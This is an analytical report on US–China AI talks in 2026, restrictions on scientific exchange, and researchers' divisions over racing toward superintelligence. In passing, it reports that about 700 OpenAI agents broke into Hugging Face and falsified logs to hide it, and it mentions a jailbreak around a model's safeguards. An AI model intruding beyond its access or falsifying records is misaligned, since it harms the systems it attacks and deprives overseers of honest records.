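These are different rules. Suppose a general orders an air campaign and AI then chooses the targets without asking anyone. The last version allows this because a person launched the operation, but the first would forbid it if choosing a target counts as a military decision. "Involved" is also vague, since it could mean giving an order or merely watching a screen.

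VOA reports that the understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks. According to Xinhua, Xi told Trump that the two countries should "prevent security risks associated with AI and ensure that AI remains under human control". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) prints this beside Bessent's version. Xi did not mention military operations in that sentence, so a shared general principle is better documented than a rule on military AI. Such a rule would be almost impossible to verify even if it were written down.

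The understanding would also have to be compatible with both armed forces' plans. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to decide faster than its adversaries, and that commanders under pressure may come to rely on AI recommendations unless governments define which decisions people must make. In the United States, Pete Hegseth had announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September to expand the use of AI and drones, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. That command could operate freely under the loosest version of the understanding.

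Trump's account of the meeting went further than Bessent's in one respect, as he said that both countries wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and had agreed on some "joint guardrails". He did not say what the guardrails were, and he would not accept rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". At the summit he also opposed "any form of globalist regulation", and back in Washington he repeated that "whoever wins SI wins".

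It is unclear whether the formal round of the dialogue planned for November took place. In September, Trump and Xi agreed to support each other as hosts of the Shenzhen summit and the December G20 summit near Miami, where they expect to meet again. The known preparations concern trade more than AI. The Board of Trade, which the two countries set up after the May summit, held its first meeting by video on 13 November, and its agriculture working group was due to meet soon (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

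### The timing of the agreements

| Date | Alarming AI event in the preceding months | Trade truce? | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023, Woodside | None comparable to those of 2026 | No | Agreement to hold talks |
| May 2024, Geneva | None comparable | No | None |
| November 2024, Lima | None comparable | No | Statement on nuclear weapons |
| October 2025, trade truce | None comparable | Yes | None |
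| May 2026, Beijing | Mythos | Yes | Agreement to launch a dialogue |
| September 2026, Washington | Attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents | Yes | Dialogue and incident channel |
| November 2026, Shenzhen | Further incidents involving OpenAI's agents | Yes | Oral understanding on military AI |

Either American leverage or fear could explain why China returned to talks in May, because Mythos made the American lead look larger and also frightened people in both governments. The American government's interest in an emergency channel points more towards fear, since a country that was only benefiting from its growing strength would not need one.

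### Has China conceded anything?

If American leverage brought China to the talks, we would expect China to have made concessions as well as agreeing to meet. A government makes a concession when it gives up something it would otherwise have kept or done, and it can agree to talk without making one. Xi had seemed to want an emergency channel in 2023, so accepting one in 2026 was hardly a concession to American pressure. The channel binds both countries equally and probably benefits both.

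The rule on military AI could be a Chinese concession if it kept China's military from using automation it wanted. It would then be an American concession too, since the US military wants much the same automation. But neither military is known to have changed its plans because of the understanding.

One change in China's behaviour does fit the leverage explanation. In Geneva the Chinese delegation turned almost at once to export controls, but in September Beijing accepted the dialogue and the channel without any announced relief from those controls. Chan thinks China has become more willing to discuss an agreement as it appears to fall behind. This fits the timing, but China was also behind in 2024, when the talks failed. It may have accepted the later terms because they required so little of it.

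Remler expects China's weakness to have the opposite effect. He doubts that Beijing would see uncontrollable AI as a problem to solve through negotiation, especially "from a perceived position of disadvantage". The Los Angeles Times suggests that if China did negotiate, it might use its position to ask for special treatment. It cites China's entry into the World Trade Organization and its cybersecurity talks with the Obama administration. Washington later came to think that the terms had hurt American companies. These cases don't show that the same will happen in AI, but they are a reason not to assume that the weaker side must offer more.

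Chen's article also fits poorly with the idea that the American lead is making China yield. He treats the best American models as a threat and responds with plans for tighter security and more development. He was writing for a domestic audience, and a minister of state security would probably not advertise a willingness to compromise. Still, if pressure were working, one would expect some sign of it in the September terms that Beijing agreed to afterwards, and there is none.

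An advocate of leverage can reply that the lead is still too small. McGuire says China remains close enough to believe it can catch up, and the lead is still well short of what Anthropic hopes for. Washington has also never named a limit on AI that China would have to accept. The talks since 2023 are therefore a poor test of what a larger lead and a specific demand might achieve. For the same reason, an advocate can't cite the channel or the dialogue as proof that leverage works.

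### Were both governments frightened?

The timing supports this explanation better, at least for Washington. The White House had ignored Sullivan's advice, but within weeks of Mythos it began looking for a channel for talks with China and reversed its position on regulating the release of American models. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that shared alarm was the cause. They had a reason to make the reversal sound prudent, but the evidence that it happened doesn't depend on their account.

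Fear explains the governments' response to the July attack less well. About 700 of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and falsified logs to try to hide what they had done. The governments then missed their first dialogue meeting and returned to the subject just before the September summit. If fear had determined the timing, they should have hurried to hold that meeting.

Fear of AI also did not change Trump's opposition to a slowdown. He called the danger a hoax while officials below him, Bessent in particular, did most of the work on the channel. This suggests that part of the administration was alarmed enough about AI to seek better communication with China.

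China's fear of losing control of AI is growing but is probably not its main concern. Chan notes that Xi mentioned technological loss of control in a prominent speech in July, that official documents refer to it more often, and that Beijing is watching the American incidents closely. Chen worried more about foreign spies, propaganda and cyberattacks. Fear of its own AI gives China a reason to slow down, but fear of American AI gives it a reason to build more.

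The incident channel is useful whether the two governments fear the technology or each other more. If hundreds of American AI agents broke into a Chinese hospital's network, Beijing might take it for an attack ordered by Washington, and both governments would want a quick way to clear that up. A limit on development would require both to believe that the technology was more dangerous than their rival, and neither has acted as if it believes this.

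### AI on the trade calendar

All the AI agreements of 2026 came out of summits that also dealt with trade. In September the governments discussed AI during "consultations on economic and trade issues", according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Bessent, who led the American side and is responsible for the economy, used those meetings to press for the incident channel. The resulting fact sheet listed the channel alongside more favourable tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction and Chinese purchases of 10 million tonnes of American coal. The two sides also extended the trade truce from 10 November to 10 January 2027. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) describes a November speech in which Bessent presented trade, investment and AI together.

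The trade calendar explains why the dialogue could miss its planned meeting after the alarm in July and then advance in September. It does not explain why AI joined the agenda, because the truce was already six months old when the presidents agreed to the dialogue in May, and the agreements in Woodside and Lima came without any truce. Mythos better explains the change in the spring.

There is also no evidence that either side made a concession on AI in return for one on tariffs. Both presidents wanted a stable relationship and results to announce, and they could set up an AI channel without giving up much. In CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, Agence France-Presse judged that the promise to keep meeting was perhaps the September summit's biggest achievement for both sides. Kennedy thought a lack of firm limits on AI probably suited Trump and Xi "just fine".

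Beijing protested the chip rule of 16 November, but the Shenzhen meeting went ahead and Bessent still announced an agreement. This suggests that AI agreements do not depend closely on good economic relations. But the agreement was unwritten, and Beijing may have been protecting the truce and the December summit rather than the AI talks.

A better test may come if the truce lapses on 10 January. If the two governments kept using an incident channel through a new trade war, that would be good evidence that they valued it for its own sake. Triolo thinks such a channel could remain useful in periods of high tension, provided each side can protect sensitive information.

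## Scientific exchange between the rivals' researchers

Governments can set up an incident channel in a few months, but researchers would have to develop the methods for checking a limit on AI. Many AI researchers in the United States earned their first degree in China. The rivalry has made it harder for researchers in the two countries to meet, publish together and use the same models. But the growth of Chinese science explains some of the separation that looks political.

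The best-known American measure was the China Initiative, which the Justice Department launched in November 2018 against economic espionage. According to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026), the initiative ended up targeting mainly scholars of Chinese heritage. The department closed it in 2022, but researchers are still cautious. Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University, told the magazine that people worry about whether they should even give a talk at a Chinese university. A professor at an American public university said he now sees hardly any applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University.

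Both governments also restrict travel. InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026), a Greek report, describes American visa limits on some Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that work with China's military. Beijing can stop citizens from leaving China for months or years if they break its export controls in a way that threatens industrial or technological security. Secrecy at the leading companies also limits exchange, because an engineer who works on an unreleased model can't discuss it with outside colleagues in any country.

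### The dispute over NeurIPS

NeurIPS is among the most prestigious conferences in machine learning, and in 2025 China overtook the United States in the number of papers presented there. On 23 March 2026 its organisers published a handbook with a rule against submissions from anyone on one American sanctions list. They mistakenly linked to a government search tool that covers many more restrictions, so the rule seemed to bar Huawei, SenseTime and dozens of other Chinese organisations.

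Two days later, the China Computer Federation called on Chinese researchers to stop submitting papers to NeurIPS and to refuse to work for the conference, according to Global Times' *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy*. On 27 March, NeurIPS (2026) apologised, blaming a miscommunication with its lawyers and saying it had never meant to go beyond its legal obligations. The same day, the China Association for Science and Technology, an influential national body, stopped funding travel to the 2026 conference and said it would not count papers accepted there in its evaluations.

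CAST later softened this in a second notice, summarised in 聯合新聞網's *中國科協：不資助學者參加2026年NeurIPS會議*, which said that researchers were free to submit, could pay with other money, and could ask the relevant scientific society to recognise a 2026 paper. Yet a Chinese scientist told The Wire China in April that many of his peers would not submit, for fear that it would look "politically incorrect" and damage their careers. In both countries, fear seems to keep researchers from doing things the rules allow.

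Even the narrower sanctions list can exclude scientists. Machine Heart's *ICLR Retracts Oral Acceptance Over Sanctions* relays a social media post saying that ICLR, another leading conference, accepted a paper and then rejected it because its authors worked at a sanctioned Russian state institute for AI. American law may not require such rejections. According to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026), the Treasury Department said in 2004 that ordinary peer review and copyediting are permissible, but that rewriting or co-authoring a sanctioned party's paper could be illegal. But that position is more than twenty years old, and a conference that misjudges the law risks a penalty, so organisers have reason to be strict.

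Chinese participation continued despite the dispute. NeurIPS invited Liu Tieyan to speak at its December meeting. The headline of 网易's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026) calls him the first invited speaker from a university or research institute in mainland China.

### Bans on using American models

Researchers increasingly need frontier models to do their work, and both American companies and the American government now limit who may use them. Anthropic already barred customers in China, and in September 2025 it extended the bar to any organisation more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in a restricted region, wherever it operates. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) explains that Chinese companies had gained access through foreign subsidiaries, and calls China an adversarial nation. An executive put the cost at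 "the low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). That cost makes the security motive more credible, although some of the excluded customers also compete with Anthropic.

Anthropic's rule depends on who owns a researcher's employer, so a Chinese citizen at Stanford could keep using Claude, while an American at a Chinese-owned laboratory in California could not. The US government's directive of June 2026 depended on nationality instead. It covered two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The directive led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 for everyone. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier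 model.

The government was apparently worried about a way around the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from finding software vulnerabilities. According to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*, Anthropic said it had received only "verbal evidence of a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". Restricting access by nationality is a poor way to control such a risk, because an American criminal could use the same jailbreak and most foreign researchers have no wish to. The directive also applied to citizens of allied countries. It showed researchers from any foreign country that they could lose access to their tools overnight, even if they worked for the company that made them.

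### Is joint research shrinking?

Studies of joint research disagree partly because some count joint papers and others measure their share of all papers. Suppose Chinese researchers publish 10,000 AI papers in a year, 1,000 of them with Americans. If the total later doubles and the joint papers rise to 1,100, the number of joint papers has grown by 10 percent, but their share of Chinese output has fallen from 10 to 5.5 percent.

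The number of AI papers written jointly by American and Chinese researchers roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021, but rose by only 2.1 percent in 2021, according to Stanford figures in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026). Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney, who analysed 1.4 million publications, told The Wire China that the two countries' collaboration in AI peaked in 2019 and that the share of joint papers has since declined.

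*Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026) compares collaboration between the rivals' researchers with the level expected from each country's total output. Between 2000 and 2021, collaboration grew but remained below that level, and the gap became more statistically significant. This is weaker evidence of a widening split than it may appear, because the same proportional gap becomes more significant as the number of papers grows.

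The growth of China's domestic research explains part of the fall in the share of its papers with international co-authors. *The Securitization of Science* (2026) found that this share fell in all 20 fields it examined between 2018 and 2022, including by 2.7 percentage points in engineering and 17.3 in psychology. If restrictions on sensitive technology were the main cause, the share should have fallen further in engineering than in psychology. The paper points instead to domestic research, which grew faster than international work in every field. But the pandemic also disrupted every field in those years, so the pattern does not separate its effect from that of domestic growth.

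*Changes in Manuscript Length, Research Team Size, and International Collaboration* (2026) examined 76,338 manuscripts submitted to the journal *PLOS ONE* by researchers from many countries who were not native English speakers. Their collaboration with English-speaking co-authors dipped in 2020 and 2021, partly recovered in 2022 and then fell much further. By 2025, the odds of having such a co-author were 36 percent lower than in 2019. The pandemic can hardly explain the later fall, which began after it had eased, and rivalry with China cannot explain all of a fall across so many countries. AI writing tools may have contributed, because an author who can polish a paper with a chatbot has less need of an English-speaking colleague.

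In machine learning, the share of papers with international co-authors fell from 2020 to 2024, and *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* links this to fewer joint papers by Chinese and American researchers. The decline is less visible at the top of the field. An earlier WIRED analysis, cited in the magazine's *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics*, found that American and Chinese researchers had largely continued to publish together at NeurIPS. Political pressure has probably slowed collaboration in AI, but these studies cannot show by how much, because none compares researchers exposed to the pressure with similar researchers who were not.

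### What the China Initiative did to scientists

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*, made such a comparison. They took 6,926 scientists in the United States who had written at least three papers with Chinese colleagues between 2009 and 2013, and matched them with 13,685 whose foreign co-authors all came from other countries. The two groups had similar fields, funding, output and career stages before the China Initiative. If $A_0$ and $A_1$ are the average logarithm of yearly funding in the first group before and after 2018, and $B_0$ and $B_1$ are the same for the second group, the basic estimate is

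$$(A_1 - A_0) - (B_1 - B_0).$$

Comparing scientists who had Chinese co-authors with those who didn't cancels out anything that hit both groups equally, including much of the pandemic's effect. After further adjustments, the result for federal funding was −0.193, which means that scientists with Chinese co-authors received 17.5 percent less than they otherwise would have ($e^{-0.193} \approx 0.825$). By the end of 2021, 8 percent of them had stopped publishing, compared with 5 percent of the others. The losses were concentrated in fields close to the strategic competition, including engineering and computing.

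Many scientists changed their research topics, and those who did lost less money. Changing topics did not help in the most sensitive fields, such as nanotechnology and digital hardware, and it gave little protection to early-career scientists or those of Asian descent.

The pandemic may have cost scientists with Chinese partners more projects than other scientists, because China kept its borders closed longer than most countries. That would explain a drop in papers better than a drop in American grants. Some of the lost funding may also be money that scientists never applied for. In *Caught in the Crossfire* (2022), a survey of scientists of Chinese origin in the United States, a majority reported a chilling effect from possible investigations. Engineers and computer scientists were especially likely to consider avoiding federal grants, and junior faculty were especially likely to consider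 leaving the country.

It is harder to show how many researchers left. *Recent insights into the impact of geopolitical tensions* (2024) counted 1,078 computer science professors of Chinese descent at American universities and found that about half had entered American academia after 2018. The paper takes this as evidence that tensions drove out their older colleagues. But the count includes only professors who are still there, and growing departments that hired many young professors would produce the same figure.

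### Where Chinese-trained researchers work

The best recent data on researchers' migration come from a September 2026 study by Carnegie China, part of an American think tank. It traced the education and careers of 10,280 researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2025, about 40 percent of the conference's authors. *최상위 AI 인재들, 美보다 中 많이 선택…韓 4위 부상*, a report in the Korean newspaper 세계일보, compares this group with an earlier sample.

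| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All authors who work in the United States | 46% | 34% |
| All authors who work in China | 27% | 41% |
| All authors with a first degree from China | 46% | 57% |
| Of these Chinese graduates, share working in China | 57% | 69% |
| Of these Chinese graduates, share working in the United States | 32% | 21% |

Most of the decline in the American share reflects growth in the number of authors from elsewhere, above all China, who publish at the conference, rather than Chinese researchers abandoning the United States. Chinese graduates working in the United States made up about 15 percent of the whole sample in 2022 (32 percent of 46 percent) and 12 percent in 2025 (21 percent of 57 percent), so they account for only about 3 of the 12 points that the United States lost. Their share of authors working in the United States rose from about 32 to 36 percent.

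China's gain of 14 points comes almost entirely from its own graduates. About half of it is due to China training more authors, and about half to a larger proportion of them staying. Only the second half could be an effect of American policy, and Chinese employers also influence it. According to InfoCom, Damien Ma, who wrote the study with Yang Binyi, told an interviewer that obstacles in the United States push researchers away while companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI attract them with pay close to Silicon Valley's.

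The United States remains the most popular foreign destination for researchers. In the 2025 sample, 2,300 people with first degrees from elsewhere worked there, while only 155 people with American first degrees worked abroad. The sample probably understates American strength, because researchers who work on secret models don't appear in conference papers. Google fell from first to seventh place among authors' institutions between 2022 and 2025, perhaps partly because it publishes less.

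Chinese graduates make up more than a third of the American-based researchers in the sample, so a policy that drove them home would weaken the lead it was meant to protect and make it harder for the United States to negotiate from that lead.

### The case for restrictions

The security case starts with Anthropic's argument that Chinese law may require companies under Beijing's control to share data or cooperate with its intelligence services, making it hard for them to resist wherever they operate. People can also take away knowledge that never appears in a paper, such as how to rescue a failing large training run. Models that are good at breaking into computers increase the risk. In a post quoted by LBC, Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, defended the June 2026 directive by saying that some things are "more important than revenue cycles".

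These arguments support tight control over model weights, unreleased models and training details, but they give much weaker support for keeping Chinese institutions out of conferences. If NeurIPS refuses a paper from Huawei, Americans may lose a chance to learn what Huawei has found, while Huawei can still read everyone else's papers. Delip Rao, an AI researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, told The Wire China that Western researchers invented the architecture behind today's models but that DeepSeek and Alibaba have since changed how the industry works. He expects a "massive loss" if researchers retreat into national groups.

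Broad restrictions also encourage China to build its own institutions. After the NeurIPS dispute, CAST and other national bodies asked the organisers of Chinese AI conferences how to make those conferences more competitive. If the best Chinese work moved to them, American researchers would find it harder to judge how far China lags behind the United States.

### What the rivals can still share

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) reports that American and Chinese researchers still work together more than those of any other two countries. In AI safety research, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common source of foreign co-authors for Americans and remained so through 2022. But Americans wrote most of their safety papers without foreign co-authors.

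Scientists also meet in unofficial talks, which diplomats call track-two dialogues. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together Western and Chinese academics, who publish consensus statements. At their meeting in Venice, they named methods for verifying claims about AI systems as an area for joint work. Thirty countries, including the United States and China, took part in an international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI, whose interim version appeared in May 2024. The statements and the report don't bind governments, but they give officials text that experts from both countries have already accepted, which could help when delegations disagree about the danger, as they did in Geneva.

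Cold War rivals shared safety technology too. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorization. The United States, then the leader, had good reason to share them, because an accidental Soviet launch would have hit America, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets.

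Bucknall and colleagues ask which AI research would meet a similar test. They consider four dangers in four areas of work.

| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival more | Reveals secrets | Allows sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Unlikely if they only confirm declared facts | Small if limited to what all sides know | Possible, for instance about chips or a data centre's security | A hidden flaw could let a cheat pass inspection |
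| Protocols and standards | Unlikely, since they codify existing knowledge | Minimal | Avoidable by choosing the topic | No direct access to AI, but states may bend standards |
| Shared software and computers | Possible, since most tools have several uses | Possible, but partners would probably notice | Possible if built on national systems | Partners could misuse computers or tamper with code |
| Tests of models | Mostly indirect, by setting targets for developers | Real, since methods that draw out abilities also improve models | High for cyberattacks, low for bias | Low for test questions, higher for joint testing |

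They judge verification methods and protocols to be the easier areas. The judgement is convincing for protocols, since agreeing on a shared definition of an AI incident requires little of anyone. Such a definition would still help the two governments decide what to report through the new incident channel. Verification matters more, because many of the tools needed for an agreement on training do not exist yet. Researchers could develop some of them on old chips and openly available models, long before either government was ready to sign an agreement.

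Doing this work jointly also makes sense because neither Beijing nor Washington is likely to trust a meter that only the other side has designed. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying outsiders to find hidden flaws.

Everyone who wrote the paper works at a Western institution, so its table shows what Western researchers think is safe to share. Chinese officials might disagree, for example about the design of domestic chips. American rules could also limit such exchanges. A meter for Huawei's chips would need help from Huawei's engineers, and American researchers would probably need their government's permission to work with them.

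## How AI researchers divide over racing

Some researchers develop ways to verify compliance with a limit on AI, while others build the models such a limit would cover. Very few want a race for its own sake. They disagree about how soon superintelligence will arrive, whether someone else would build it if they held back, whether a careful developer could control it, and whether China would slow down along with the United States.

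### The positions and their premises

Researchers who want to build powerful AI first, and safely, think it is coming whether or not they help, and would rather its first builders understood the danger. Like Amodei, they think careful developers can make a disaster much less likely. In their view, a company that stopped would lose its influence over how other developers train and test their models.

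Others want a lead mainly in order to negotiate. Aschenbrenner and Anthropic's policy paper take this view, and Amodei partly shares it. The Indian Express reports that in September he argued for widening the American lead over the next three to five years, which could give both countries more room to negotiate limits later. He would start with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons, and perhaps go on to a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself.

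Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wants companies and countries to slow down together. In a comment on the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), he writes that the world is in a "deadly race" that nobody is willing to leave unilaterally. People who share his view think that even well-intentioned developers need more time, and that only an agreement can provide it. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wants companies to start designing the mechanisms for such an agreement before the US government gets involved.

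Tegmark and the Future of Life Institute, which he heads, want a ban on superintelligence. More than 50,000 people have signed the institute's letter in favor of a moratorium, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute also wants an international halt. They argue that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, no matter who builds it.

Another group rejects the premise that superintelligence is near. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change economies over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations adopt new methods slowly. If they are right, a lead of a few months in building models has little strategic value, and governments should focus more on making society resilient to accidents and misuse.

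| Position | Is superintelligence near? | Could a careful developer control it? | What if American companies slowed down alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build first and safely | Probably | Probably | Someone less careful would get there first |
| Lead in order to negotiate | Probably | Probably, given time | China would catch up, and the leverage would go |
| Pace by agreement | Quite possibly | Unclear without more time | Others would carry on, so all must slow together |
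| Stop | Quite possibly | Not with present knowledge | The danger would remain until a ban covered everyone |
| Normal technology | No | Ordinary safety measures should do | It would make little strategic difference |

Many people combine these positions. Amodei runs a company that builds frontier models, wants a larger American lead and signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

Chinese researchers don't fit neatly into the table. Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, is trying to build AGI but doubts that larger language models will achieve it. Like Andrew Yao, he thinks AGI will need to act in the physical world, so he has less reason to see the American lead in language models as decisive. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet Waves in 2024 that the real gap with the United States was between originality and imitation, and that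 China could not remain a follower forever. He wanted to do original work, not to dictate terms to America, though that might not reassure an American worried about losing the lead. Liu Shengyu, the DeepSeek researcher who distrusts Anthropic and OpenAI, wants instead to keep good AI open and cheap.

Kwan Yee Ng works on international governance at Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy in Beijing. She told Transformer that spreading AI through the economy suits China's strengths, which include "abundant sector-specific data and mid-level talent". She thinks talk of a race "crowds out room for more meaningful policy and engagement". These are the views of only a few people, and a Chinese researcher who thought Beijing was being reckless would have good reason not to say so.

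### Why the same job can look like safety work or racing

Jacob Coxon, a British researcher, worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. In 2026 he left OpenAI for Anthropic because Anthropic was known for its safety work, but he resigned four months later. According to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek article based on a Wall Street Journal report, he still thought the company's safety efforts were sincere but had concluded that no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses people without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

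A simple calculation shows how people with the same fears can disagree about such a job. Suppose that a company has a chance $p$ of building superintelligence first, and that a new safety team would cut the risk of disaster from the company's system by $r$ percentage points. By making the company more competitive, the team also brings superintelligence forward by $m$ months for everyone, and each lost month adds $h$ points of risk. The team does more good than harm if

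$$p\,r > m\,h.$$

If $p$ is 40 percent and the team cuts the risk from 10 to 9 percent, the benefit is 0.4 percentage points. If the team also speeds up the race by one month ($m$ = 1) and each lost month adds half a point of risk, the harm is 0.5 points, so the team makes the overall risk slightly worse. But if a rival would have built superintelligence just as soon anyway, $m$ is zero and joining the company clearly helps.

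For anyone who believes that a rival sets the pace, the rival's existence therefore settles the question. But the rival's employees can reason in the same way. If researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek all assume that the others set the pace, none of them counts the months by which they are jointly shortening the timeline.

In the resignation statement that Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* prints in Turkish, Jacob Coxon writes that many people at OpenAI have not absorbed how great the risks are, while people at Anthropic understand them well but believe that nobody else will act responsibly, so they must get there first. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he told Axios that companies use excessive fear of both OpenAI and China to justify going faster. By his account, then, Anthropic's staff can justify racing by pointing to an American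 competitor as well as a Chinese one.

Companies and investors also cite competition with China when arguing against regulation. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety tests before the release of powerful models. According to Transformer, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on Trump's AI Action Plan, and gave competition with China as a reason to loosen copyright rules for training data. Researchers who hear the argument used this broadly may stop believing it even where it is sound.

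### The July letter

On 28 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, employees of nearly a dozen AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked Washington for a way to slow AI and had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to The Next Web. The number rose to 1,224 the next day, and Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, later counted 1,324. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

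The signatories fear that AI research will soon be automated and outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They note that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They ask Washington to support international work on the technical and political means of deliberately slowing AI development.

Anthropic endorsed the letter. OpenAI said the world may need to pace AI "at some point in the future", according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that Google told Bloomberg only that it was committed to developing AI safely.

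The open letter's wording helps explain its wide support. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, points out that the signatories want the ability to slow down later and do not ask for a slowdown now. They also avoid the word "pause" and leave the worst dangers vague. He considers this skilful because people could sign without agreeing on how great the risk is. Fortune (2026) calls the language "notably careful and slightly vague".

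The comments show that signatories understood the request differently. Gao wants to slow a race that he thinks could kill everyone. Christian Ryan of Anthropic writes, as a foreign national, that an American-backed effort is existential for "the liberties of the free world" and for everyone's prosperity. Someone could share Ryan's view and still want the United States to stay well ahead.

The letter may nonetheless have made it easier for companies to coordinate. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes companies that all see a possible need to slow down but feel unable to go first. If they would prefer to slow down together, their situation is closer to the stag hunt than to the prisoner's dilemma, and they mainly need confidence that the others will slow down too. Schulman signed to help establish "common knowledge" that the companies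 may need to coordinate. More than a thousand public signatures make it easier for each company to believe that its competitors might agree. The signatures provide much less reassurance about China, since the best-known signatories all work for American companies.

### Coxon's resignation and the reply from inside Anthropic

Coxon announced his resignation on 8 September. He wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him and said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

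Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he expected it would have to as the pressure grew, because people under pressure to race "have to cut corners". He was therefore objecting to the race itself more than to anything he had witnessed, which makes his resignation weak evidence of misconduct at Anthropic. He left two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he had no obvious financial reason to exaggerate the power of the company's technology.

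Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was right about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). The percentage is his personal estimate, but his statement about the lack of a plan carries more weight because he is responsible for that work.

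Hubinger stayed and Coxon left, although they largely agree about the risk. Stanciuc concludes that people in the industry feel trapped, since whoever stopped would leave the technology to those who worry about it least. This is probably the main reason that people who agree about the danger still disagree about what to do. Coxon nevertheless thinks the Hugging Face attack made an agreement among American companies more feasible, though he doubts that the world is on course to avoid a global race. He says avoiding one might require something as costly as a temporary ban on making models more capable.

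### What the heads of the companies now say

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* four days after Coxon's posts. Altman wrote that he agreed and that OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks. Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also supported the essay, according to Alberto Romero, who writes the newsletter *The Algorithmic Bridge*. When Trump refused to slow down, Altman answered that Trump could win the Nobel Peace Prize. Romero found a range of opinions among readers, from those who dismissed the essay as marketing before Anthropic's share sale to those who complained that pacing was nowhere near enough.

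Anthropic has since slowed some of its own work. In November it announced that it had delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. It also introduced a trial 14-day wait before using a new model to research the next one, and moved more than 100 employees from capabilities to safety and alignment, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. These steps are better evidence of a change than an essay is, but six weeks is much less than the year or two Amodei hopes to gain. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic and OpenAI have not given outside evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, because they want to protect their intellectual property.

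Alexandr Wang seems to have moved further. As head of Scale AI, which had a $249 million Pentagon deal, he told a House subcommittee that the country quickest to integrate new technology into "war-fighting" wins. In January 2025 he placed the newspaper advertisement urging Trump to win the "AI War". On 22 November 2026, by then Meta's chief AI officer, he published an essay, *Superintelligence is Arriving*, in which he wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of AI that improved itself without limits. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes his criticism of a "lazy" belief in the industry that superintelligence is inevitable and the only task left is to make it safe. That belief is close to the reasoning of people who want to build it first and safely.

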